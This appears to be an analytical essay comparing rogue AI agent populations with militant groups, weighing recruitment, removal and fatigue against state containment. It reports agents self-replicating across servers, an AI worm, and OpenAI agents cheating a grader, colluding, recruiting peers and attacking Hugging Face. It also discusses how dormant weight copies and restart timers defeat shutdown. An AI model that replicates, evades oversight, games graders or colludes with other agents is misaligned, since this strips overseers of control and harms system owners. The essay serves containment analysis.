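Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. With no further human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different planted flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

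Even a 6% success rate could be enough for fast growth if targets were plentiful. An agent would need about 17 attempts per copy, which would take less than a day at an hour each. No human group trains a full member that quickly. But the agent would spend most of its time finding a suitable machine, since few servers on the internet have the right chips and even fewer are vulnerable. Air and colleagues did not test this search, but they think it is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

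Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not alarmed. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the agents had carried out fairly standard steps in a cyberattack, and he worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks. He considered it infeasible for now that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate itself, because it needs too much computing power. This is a good argument against expecting the strongest models to spread from server to server, but the Qwen3.6-27B agents spread with a model that runs on one chip.

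In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led by the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a worm built around an open-weight model from 2025 would spread through a whole network. They released it 15 times, for a week each time, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Unlike Conficker, whose code was fixed, this worm examined each machine and worked out an attack to suit it. On average it copied itself onto 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and in two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

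Most of those machines could not have run the model. Only five machines on the network were meant to have a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs AI models. An infected camera or office computer had to send its queries to a machine with a GPU. A count of infected machines therefore overstates the size of such a population, because most of them extend its reach without adding capacity to run the model.

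The worm took about five days, or roughly four doublings, to reach half the network. The curve looked more like a straight line than exponential growth, and it flattened as the easy targets ran out. It was also slow for a worm. In 2017, WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

Even this pace may overstate how fast the worm would spread on real networks. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, all of them could reach one another, and none ran antivirus software or a firewall. A shared pool of GPUs ran the model in the main runs, so the worm never had to wait for computing power. (In a separate test, it set up its own model on a new GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.) The researchers had also written the tools that installed each copy, because the model made too many mistakes when it tried this unaided.

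Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the worm was at best a laboratory demonstration in a "target-rich test environment". He thought even basic monitoring could flag some of its activity. David Lie, a Toronto professor who knew the work but was not involved in it, was more worried and called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. They disagree less than it seems, because Agee was judging whether the worm would work against a defended company today, while Lie was urging researchers to build countermeasures before a better one appears.

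In both experiments, people told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests, although models under particular pressures have tried to copy their weights elsewhere.

### Winning over agents already running

The best evidence that agents can recruit one another comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

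On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs, agents could not break in using the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that they all used to install software.

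On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help on this service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the service had become a shared message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that would grade the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers they had. Instead they organised research projects involving hundreds of agents. One of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find data showing how the grader worked.

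Early on 11 July, when an agent first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose steeply, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active during this period joined. About 700 took part in total. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help with the shared project and were generally inclined to help their peers.

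The most active coordinator, which had an unusually large budget for its own task, assigned several long-running agents to be "recruiters". They looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. One recruiter argued that the other agent had no score left to lose and that its experiment could save hundreds. Several agents agreed, and some crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information back to the board.

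The attack ended over two days. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Several noticed that their access no longer worked, and at least one decided to wait for it to come back.

These agents did not establish a self-sustaining population. They wanted better test scores, and they ran entirely on OpenAI's computers. Many of the board's later members joined because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, unaware that the new agents would find a conspiracy already under way. When the runs ended, nothing was left to replace the agents.

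The 90% figure covers only agents that were already active on an unauthorised message board, so it doesn't show what an average agent would do if a stranger asked it to join an attack. About 95% of those involved were instances of a single research model, and many had the same problem to solve. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that its summaries were slanted.

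Even with these reservations, no militant group recruits this quickly. People typically take years to join a violent group, and a careful group then spends more time vetting them. Agents joined this group within hours of finding the board, and hardly anyone vetted them, though they did encounter impersonation and some eventually began signing their messages. Recruitment was easier because most of the agents were near copies of one another. Agents built on different companies' models, with different tasks and owners, might be much harder to recruit, but nobody has yet published a comparable test with such a mix.

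A rogue population could grow without buying computers by recruiting agents that are already running. Each recruit would bring its machine, its accounts and whatever permissions its owner had given it, and the owner would keep paying the bills, perhaps unknowingly. Companies run so many agents that the pool of possible recruits is large, and it is growing. But a population made up of other people's agents could also disappear suddenly, as most of this one did when somebody or something stopped the runs. To last, the agents would have to move to machines their owners do not control, where they would face the same limits as any other copy.

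### What still limits growth

METR tried to estimate those limits in November 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered agents that earn money, obtain computers and avoid shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to a very large population. It calculated that agents that took 5% of the proceeds of a single type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It expected identity checks to slow the agents but not stop them, partly because anyone can buy gaming graphics cards in a shop. These cards made up roughly a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.

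In 2024, the main obstacle to this scenario was that AI agents could not do most of what it required. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and the Palisade and Toronto experiments have since combined the break-in and the copying into one process. Meanwhile, the leading developers have loosened their own rules on self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it from the list. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so it no longer delays a release.

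The harder question now is what agents would run on. The smaller Qwen models need one A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week. The larger one needs two newer chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. An agent on rented hardware has to earn its rent to survive, and more than that to multiply. If starting a new agent costs a week's rent in advance, an agent on a single A100 would have to clear $85 to $170 a week after its own rent to start one every two weeks. Its replacement rate would then depend on its earnings, and the hour or so that copying takes would hardly matter.

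With $200 million a year, at the low end of METR's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars, rogue agents could rent about 15,000 A100s at $1.50 an hour, and one chip can run several agents at once. But the agents would first have to win that income from human fraudsters, who also use AI, while banks and police tried to stop them. No public evidence shows a rogue agent covering its own costs for long. Stolen computing power costs the agents nothing, which is why Guan and colleagues worry about their worm, but an owner who notices someone else's work running on an expensive chip can take back control of it.

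Money is also of little use to an agent that can't open an account. Banks and many hosting companies ask customers to prove who they are, and this has been one of the harder steps for AI systems. The AI Security Institute lists obtaining money or computing power among the main abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five advanced models from early 2025 on 201 tasks related to replication. The models did well at renting servers but struggled to pass identity checks. During the attack on Hugging Face, the site rejected some of the agents' new accounts as bots because the requests came from an OpenAI server. This delayed those agents, but others had already found working logins left exposed online, and an identity check doesn't stop an agent that uses a real customer's account.

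Watkins's other objection was that copying a model creates traffic that defenders can notice. The larger Qwen model's file is about 119 gigabytes, which would stand out on an ordinary office network. It would stand out much less in the data centres that have the right chips, because engineers there move models around all day. Defenders would also have little time to notice it. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's finding that organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. Their own agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy, and the Toronto worm reached half its network in about five days. Defenders who rely on people to read the alerts would often be too late, but an automatic block on large unexplained transfers might be fast enough.

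All these limits concern computers and access to them. A rogue AI population would not have to find, vet or train recruits, so the scarcity that keeps militant groups small would not limit it. It would need money to rent suitable chips or a way to steal them, and accounts that nobody closes. In some ways, this makes containment easier for a state than containing cartels is for Mexico. The most powerful chips sit in data centres whose owners the government can identify and regulate, whereas cartels can look for recruits in every poor neighbourhood. If the lesson of the cartel study carries over, cutting off the supply of computers and accounts could do more than shutting down agents one at a time.

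That advantage depends on strong models continuing to need scarce hardware. A high-end gaming card can already run either of the smaller Qwen models. If models of that size become good enough to earn money and break into defended machines, a government would have to keep rogue agents off millions of privately owned computers as well as out of data centres.

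## Mortality: what is lost when a member or a copy is removed

A militant group can recruit someone to replace a lost member, but the recruit usually won't have that member's skills, knowledge or relationships. A bomb-maker's skill, a smuggler's memory of which border guards take bribes and a commander's standing with his suppliers can each take years to build, and they usually disappear with the person. Mortality therefore helps a state contain the group, because recruitment can't quickly replace what is lost.

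Imprisoning a militant weakens his group in many of the same ways as killing him. The group can't send a jailed bomb-maker on an operation or have him train recruits, and he may inform on the group. The political scientist Patrick Johnston notes in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) that the Italian authorities used intelligence from captured Red Brigades leaders to dismantle what was left of the group. Unlike death, prison can be temporary. Israel freed Yahya Sinwar in a prisoner exchange in 2011, after 22 years, and he went on to lead Hamas in Gaza and plan the attack of October 2023.

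### Losing a leader

Leaders should be among the hardest members to replace, so studies of "decapitation" (killing or capturing a group's leader) are probably the best evidence on how much removing a member weakens a group. Three well-known studies reach conflicting conclusions.

Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which 96 organisations lost leaders. She counted a case as a success if the group was inactive for the next two years, and only 17% were successes, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Small, young groups were the most vulnerable. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports that groups with fewer than 25 members fell apart 54% of the time, compared with 9% for groups of more than 10,000, and that no group aged 40 or over collapsed. Jordan also found that 70% of the groups whose leaders were not removed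 collapsed, a higher share than among groups whose leaders were. She concluded that removing leaders doesn't work and may even prolong a group's life.

Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), came to the opposite conclusion after studying 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. He estimated that losing a leader multiplied a group's chance of ending in a given year by between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on how long he assumed the effect to last. The effect was strongest in a group's first year, fell by about half over ten years and might be nothing after twenty. Killing and capturing leaders both shortened groups' lives, with no statistically significant difference between them, although Jordan and Johnston each found killing more effective.

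In Price's data, 70% of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, the same share that Jordan gives for groups that did not lose one. Percentages like these can mislead because a group that collapses quickly has less time to lose its leader than one that lasts for decades. Groups that never lost a leader will therefore include many short-lived ones, even if decapitation does real damage. Price's method accounts for when each loss happened, which should remove much of this distortion.

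Johnston worried about a different distortion, that governments may catch leaders mostly when the insurgents are already losing. He compared 46 successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with 72 failed ones, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, but he was only slightly ill after reportedly drinking at least half of it. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9% of the campaigns ended in an average year.

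Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, responds to both papers. Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, so his cases differ from those in the terrorism studies. Price's results suggest that about 30% of groups ended within two years of losing a leader, and Jordan points out that if a group ends ten years after the loss, it may have ended for another reason. Price thinks two years is too strict a test, and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term side effects.

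Like Johnston, a later study of civil wars, summarised in Peace Science Digest, finds that wars are more likely to end after a leader's removal, especially because the rebels become less active. But it finds no effect on the government's chance of winning, and unless the government wins militarily, there is a good chance that the rebels will regroup and fight again. Removing a leader might therefore suit a government that only wants a few quiet years better than one that wants victory.

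Price and Jordan agree that old groups survive the loss of a leader better than young ones. Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters and is hard to replace. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared no successor because he feared a coup, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group. Drug cartels replace their leaders quickly because the money attracts candidates. Jordan puts more weight on bureaucracy and popular support, an argument she develops in her book *Leadership Decapitation* (2019). Hezbollah grew stronger after Israel killed its leader Abbas Musawi in 1992, becoming the region's most powerful armed group under Hassan Nasrallah (Associated Press, 2026).

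Bureaucracy protects a group partly by keeping its knowledge outside its members' heads, in files, rules and an agreed line of succession. But the police may find the files, so secret groups tend to write down as little as they can, and they lose more when a member dies.

### Weights, instance, memory and holdings

What a rogue population loses when defenders remove an agent depends on which of four things the defenders reach: the agent's weights, its running instance, its accumulated memory, and its holdings, such as accounts, money and hijacked machines. The weights are a file that contains the agent's skills. The memory is the record of what the agent has done and learned, which AI agents routinely keep in writing.

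| Part | Does deleting the agent destroy it? | Does a backup restore it? | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if no other copy exists | Yes, completely | Minutes to about an hour |
| Running instance | Yes | A new instance can replace it | Minutes, given the weights and a suitable computer |
| Memory | Yes, apart from what the agent saved elsewhere | Yes, up to the last save | Seconds or minutes |
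| Holdings | No, but the agent's passwords and keys may go with it | Only while the passwords and keys still work | Minutes if they work, perhaps weeks or months if not |

The weights hold nearly all of an agent's general skill. The larger Qwen model's 119-gigabyte file takes around 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. No militant group can replace an expert this quickly, because even if a bomb-maker leaves a notebook behind, a novice still has to learn how to use it.

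Memory is more fragile, because the text an instance is working on sits in the computer's temporary memory and disappears when someone cuts the power. Agents on long tasks usually save notes, which take up so little space (a million words of plain text is about six megabytes) that they can be backed up often. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ended their own runs, but they had already sent what they learned to the others. If an agent works something out and never saves it, that knowledge is lost, and another instance may need hours or days to rediscover it.

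Holdings are the hardest part to restore, because other people control them. A backup can contain the password to a rented server, but the password is useless once the hosting company has closed the account. The owner of a hijacked machine can fix the flaw that let the agent in, and banks can freeze deposits. Bitcoin is an exception, since anyone with the secret key can spend it. But if defenders delete every copy of the key, the money is lost. Relationships can be lost too, since a human accomplice who has dealt with one agent for months may not trust its replacement.

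So skill survives as long as one usable copy of the weights does, while memory and holdings can be lost. This changes how Price's two conditions for decapitation apply. An agent that coordinates hundreds of others may matter a great deal while it is running, but any instance of the same model can take over, and with the coordinator's notes it could do so within minutes. Shutting down the coordinator does more lasting damage if defenders also destroy the notes and lock the population out of its accounts.

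### Removing 99% in a day

Suppose a state removes 99% of a hostile group in one day and then returns to its usual level of pressure. The table shows what happens next to the imaginary groups from the recovery arithmetic above, which had settled at 2,000 militants and 8,000 agents. Each figure is a percentage of the group's former size.

| Case | Next day | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
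| Militants who still gain 100 recruits a month | 1% | 15% | 46% |
| Militants whose 20 survivors must find the recruits | 1% | about 1% | under 2% |
| AI agents, no dormant copy | 1% | 65% | 100% |
| AI agents, all removed, one restarted from a dormant copy | 0.01% | 2% | 100% |

The first row assumes implausibly fast recruitment, because 20 frightened survivors could hardly vet and train 100 people a month. The second row assumes that they recruit in proportion to their number, at five times the rate estimated for Mexico's cartels. Even in the first row, the group would have recovered only nearly half its numbers by the end of the year. About 11 of its 900 or so members would have belonged to it before the operation, so it would have recovered very little of its experience.

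A militant group can keep a reserve, such as a sleeper cell or a leadership in exile. Fifty trained members abroad would raise the starting point from 1% to 3.5% and, more importantly, give the recruits someone to learn from. But the exiles need money and somewhere to live, and some will drift away.

For the AI population, a dormant copy makes little difference when 80 agents survive with access to the weights, since each of them is already a backup. The copy matters if the state removes every running agent, because the population would otherwise end. A single agent restarted from the copy brings the population back to half its former size in about 23 weeks, compared with 11 or 12 weeks when 80 agents (1%) survive. Removing those last 80 agents would therefore gain the state less than three months, unless it also found the stored copy.

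These figures assume that the survivors can copy themselves as fast as before. They might not be able to, because an operation of this size would probably also take most of the population's accounts and stolen machines. If that cut the replacement rate from 0.5 a week to 0.2 for the whole year, the population would end at about 47% of its former size, roughly the same as the luckier militants. If a population needed many cooperating agents to grow, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, 80 might be too few, in which case it would shrink.

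Heavier everyday removal also makes recovery less likely. At a removal rate of 0.45 a week, the population had settled at 1,000, so the operation leaves 10 agents, and a year later there are only about 120. If copies and removals happen at random at those rates, all ten lineages die out about 35% of the time. A dormant copy then allows another attempt, but defenders who can't find it can still make it much less useful by keeping the removal rate high. At 0.45 a week, one restarted agent has only a 10% chance of founding a lasting population, compared with 80% at 0.10.

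### When the weights are public

If the agents run on weights stolen from a company, investigators can try to trace every stolen copy, and they might succeed if the thieves sent the file to only a few machines. No search could recover every copy of an open-weight model, so anyone who has downloaded it could start a new population after the old one is gone.

The new population would have the old one's skills but not its money, machines or notes. Defenders would benefit from starting over against an opponent whose general abilities they had already studied, but they would have to repeat the work each time somebody launched another population.

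### Silence as evidence

Nobody can prove that a secret organisation no longer exists, so researchers infer it from inactivity. Price treats a group as finished after two years without an attack, and Jordan also used a two-year test. Price acknowledges that a quiet group may be planning, recovering or waiting for a better moment. But waiting is hard for people because they need an income and a reason to stay, and some eventually talk. Long inactivity is therefore good evidence that a militant group has ended.

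A stored copy can sit unused for years. A pocket-sized one-terabyte disk holds eight copies of the 119-gigabyte file and needs no power. A dormant copy does need something to start it, such as a human sympathiser or a small program on a rented server that starts a new instance if the other agents stop reporting. The server account must stay open and paid for, but that costs far less than supporting a fugitive.

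A short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Let *p* be the probability, just after an operation, that something has survived, and let *q* be the chance that a survivor reveals itself in any two-year period. After *n* silent periods, the probability that something is still there is

$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + (1-p)}.$$

This example assumes even odds, *p* = 0.5, that a militant group or a dormant copy has survived. If a surviving group has a 90% chance (*q*) of revealing itself within two years, two years of silence reduce the probability that it survived to 9%. If a surviving copy has a 5% chance of revealing itself in the same period, two years of silence reduce the probability only to 49%, and ten years to 44%. These values of *q* are guesses, but any very small value gives a result similar to the copy's.

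A government could destroy a rogue AI population and never be able to confirm that it had. It would have to keep watching, at some expense, for as long as a revived copy could do serious harm. In practice, this would look a lot like managing the threat, even if the government had set out to end it. The danger may fade as passwords expire, software owners fix old flaws and defenders' systems improve.

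### The fragility of rogue deployments in early 2026

A reasonable objection is that present AI systems are far less durable than this. The most detailed evidence for it is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

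To survive, rogue agents would have to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake, as Rob Wiblin explains in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. They would have to keep their passwords working, create backup instances, communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces, and evade cloud logs and billing records. Current models were bad at this kind of planning. When METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, the models could barely tell them apart. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, estimated that the company would catch a real one within days, or weeks at most.

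Rebuilding lost holdings would have been difficult too. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of four runs.

The objection is right about early 2026, but it applies best to agents inside the company that made them. The company owns the machines and the logs and can cut off every instance at once, which no government could do to agents scattered across many countries. Much of the fragility also came from the agents' poor judgement, which developers are working to improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the companies have since released stronger models.

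Agents' ability to obtain the weights matters more than how long they can hide, because only a copy on an outside machine could keep running after the company shut them down. In May 2026, according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to their weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. As far as he knew, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no such protection.

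## Fatigue: ageing, burnout and software that keeps running

Militants who avoid death and prison still wear out. Fugitives sleep badly and can't easily see a doctor, so a group on the run gets less work out of its members. Some members burn out or lose faith in the group and leave. Others age out of violence over a decade or more. The people who hide the group's members, give it money and supply its recruits also grow tired of the conflict. In July 1997 the Basque separatist group ETA kidnapped and killed a young town councillor, Miguel Ángel Blanco. Millions of people across Spain marched in protest, but ETA did not give up violence until 2011.

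Burnout and ageing raise the removal rate, while war-weariness cuts recruitment. Suppose the imaginary group of 2,000, which gains 100 recruits and loses 5% of its members each month, loses 3% to the police and army and 2% to resignation. If nobody resigned, the group would settle at about 3,300 members under the same policing. If resignations continued and the surrounding community grew so tired of the war that recruitment halved, it would settle at 1,000. Fatigue can therefore keep a group much smaller than policing alone would, without extra effort by the state.

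### Why people leave terrorist groups

Memoirs provide some of the best evidence on why members quit. *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by people involved in terrorism, from bomb-makers to lookouts. The books date from 1912 to 2011 and describe 185 periods of involvement and 170 exits, according to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*. The study distinguished "push" factors inside the group from "pull" factors outside it, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty, and compared people who chose to leave on their own with people who left involuntarily.

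Push factors mattered more. The writers mostly blamed disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with leaders or other members, dissatisfaction with their daily tasks, and burnout. Loss of faith in the ideology played a part in only 29% of decisions to leave. This fits a distinction that John Horgan, one of the researchers, drew in a talk at the Wilson Center between disengagement (ceasing to take part) and deradicalisation (changing one's beliefs). If a state only wants the group to shrink, disengagement is enough.

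Fear of violence was among the reasons the writers gave least often. Peace Science Digest suggests that military action may even be counterproductive, because a common enemy can hold a group together. The memoirs are weak evidence for this. A former militant may prefer writing that his leaders betrayed the cause to admitting that he was frightened. Pursuit by an army may also cause some of the boredom, quarrels and burnout he mentions. Militants who publish memoirs in English are also an unusual sample.

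*Returning to the Fight*, which uses the same 87 accounts, found that members who left went back at relatively high rates, similar to reoffending rates among ordinary criminals, except when a whole group chose to disarm. People became less likely to return as they aged. Marriage, children and employment did not usually make return less likely in the short term, once the researchers accounted for radical beliefs and ties to people still involved. Burnout may therefore remove a member only for a while. Ageing looks more dependable, although a state may wait many years for it.

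Governments have tried to speed up departures with amnesties and exit programmes, but there is little good evidence on whether these work. Tore Bjørgo and Horgan edited a book on the subject, *Leaving Terrorism Behind*, and concluded that they lacked the data to tell. According to a review published by the American think tank FDD (2010), they complained that most governments and organisations running programmes released only the data that suited them. The memoir study found no significant link between pull factors and decisions to leave, but this is weak evidence about whether amnesties work, because many of the writers may never have been offered one.

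### Agents on long runs

AI agents don't get tired or miss their families, and developers train some of them to keep going. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI calls the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face a "highly-persistent internal model". A person assigned one of that model's impossible tasks would probably have given up long before the agents did.

Agents do have other troubles on long runs. They can lose track of their goal, make mistakes that build on one another, or use up their budget. If an agent has a chance *p* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of surviving *n* steps is

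$$(1-p)^n.$$

If *p* is 0.1%, an agent completes 175 steps about 84% of the time, but 2,000 steps only 14% of the time. The formula counts only mistakes that the agent can't correct, so these odds depend heavily on how well it recovers. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

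Running a small business is a good test of this. In one trial, reported by Futurism, an agent took over a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The AI safety company Andon Labs has since built a simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets five runs and is scored on the average amount of money it has at the end. Slides from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) put a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests they list.

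Newer models can keep a business going for a simulated year, though not a very profitable one. In the results on those slides, Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In a later version, where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the version without competitors. The simulation may also overstate the models' ability, since Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's test on the real internet.

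### Goal drift

An agent "drifts" when its behaviour moves away from the goal it started with. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with a simulated investment fund. Each agent was told to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit, and then exposed to news and messages that favoured a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. Under this pressure, all the agents tended to drift more over long runs. One cause was that, as a run went on, agents increasingly repeated the patterns in their own record instead of following their instructions.

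That result mostly does not hold for newer models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with six models, two of them in two versions, and ran each ten times. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in investments that fitted the goal) to 1 (all of it in investments that conflicted with the goal). Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted noticeably.

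Menon and colleagues then gave the other models the full record of GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps, after it had drifted, and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in the wrong direction. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version of the test, where the goal had changed halfway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

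The takeover test used a single faulty record and lasted only ten more steps, and developers have released much stronger models since. Its result still matters for a rogue AI population because a new copy often needs its predecessor's notes to continue the work, and it may pick up any fault they contain. Starting without the notes avoids this but leaves the new copy without information about the population's accounts, contacts or past failures.

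### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty rather than endurance, since an agent may finish a 40-hour task in an afternoon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year.

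The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The scoring of cheating can matter even more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and that METR considered neither figure reliable.

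Agents do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. Success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

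The gap looks larger still when the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly 27 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would be about 12 minutes. The internal estimate may be too low, because employees set some impossible tasks, and no model could reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

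Much of the work that keeps rogue agents running is like the benchmark tasks. It is easy to check, since a server either responds or it doesn't, and a failed attempt often does little harm. Deciding whom to trust, or whether an investigator has noticed something, takes judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at such tasks. A population could therefore be very good at routine upkeep and still be caught through poor judgement.

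### Could these faults replace human fatigue?

Few faults in long runs help contain a population by taking agents out of action permanently, because another agent or a simple timer can restart a faulty copy, or start a sound one from the weights or a backup.

| Fault | Does a restart clear it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Usually, if the new copy does not read the old record | Notes that can pass the drift on |
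| Accumulated errors | Yes, inside the agent | Damage elsewhere, such as a closed account or an alerted owner |
| Exhausted budget | No | The need for more money |
| Lapsed password or payment | No | The need to renew or replace the access |

In the copying model, suppose that 5% of agents break down each week, on top of the removals. At a removal rate of 0.10, the settled population falls from 8,000 to 7,000 if the breakdowns are permanent, but only to 7,900 if restarts rescue nine in ten of those agents. At a removal rate of 0.45, permanent breakdowns make the population of 1,000 die out, but with the same rate of restarts it settles at 900.

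Burnout can also lead a disillusioned militant to talk to the police or warn others against joining, which a crash can't make an AI agent do. The closest equivalent is an agent that refuses to continue because of its safety training, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training.

Neglect is a more promising substitute for fatigue. Passwords expire, payment cards lapse, and software updates break old programs. If a population loses 10% of its accounts a month and can't replace them, it will have 28% of them left after a year. The Conficker worm kept running without a maintainer, but it used other people's computers, so there were no bills to pay. Agents that rent servers need steady upkeep, but they may be able to do it themselves, since renewing a login is a short task with a clear result.

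Hosting companies could make that upkeep harder by issuing logins that expire within days and asking customers to prove their identity again every few months, though honest customers would face the extra checks too. Militants age whatever the government does, but a rogue AI population would weaken only as fast as other people withdrew its access.

### When the defenders tire

Defenders also get tired, and investigating agents takes a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times and used about $400,000 worth of free AI credits to understand less than a week of activity by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts and the agents' messages. OpenAI gave them the records and answered their questions, but investigators of a population spread over rented servers in a dozen countries could expect much less help.

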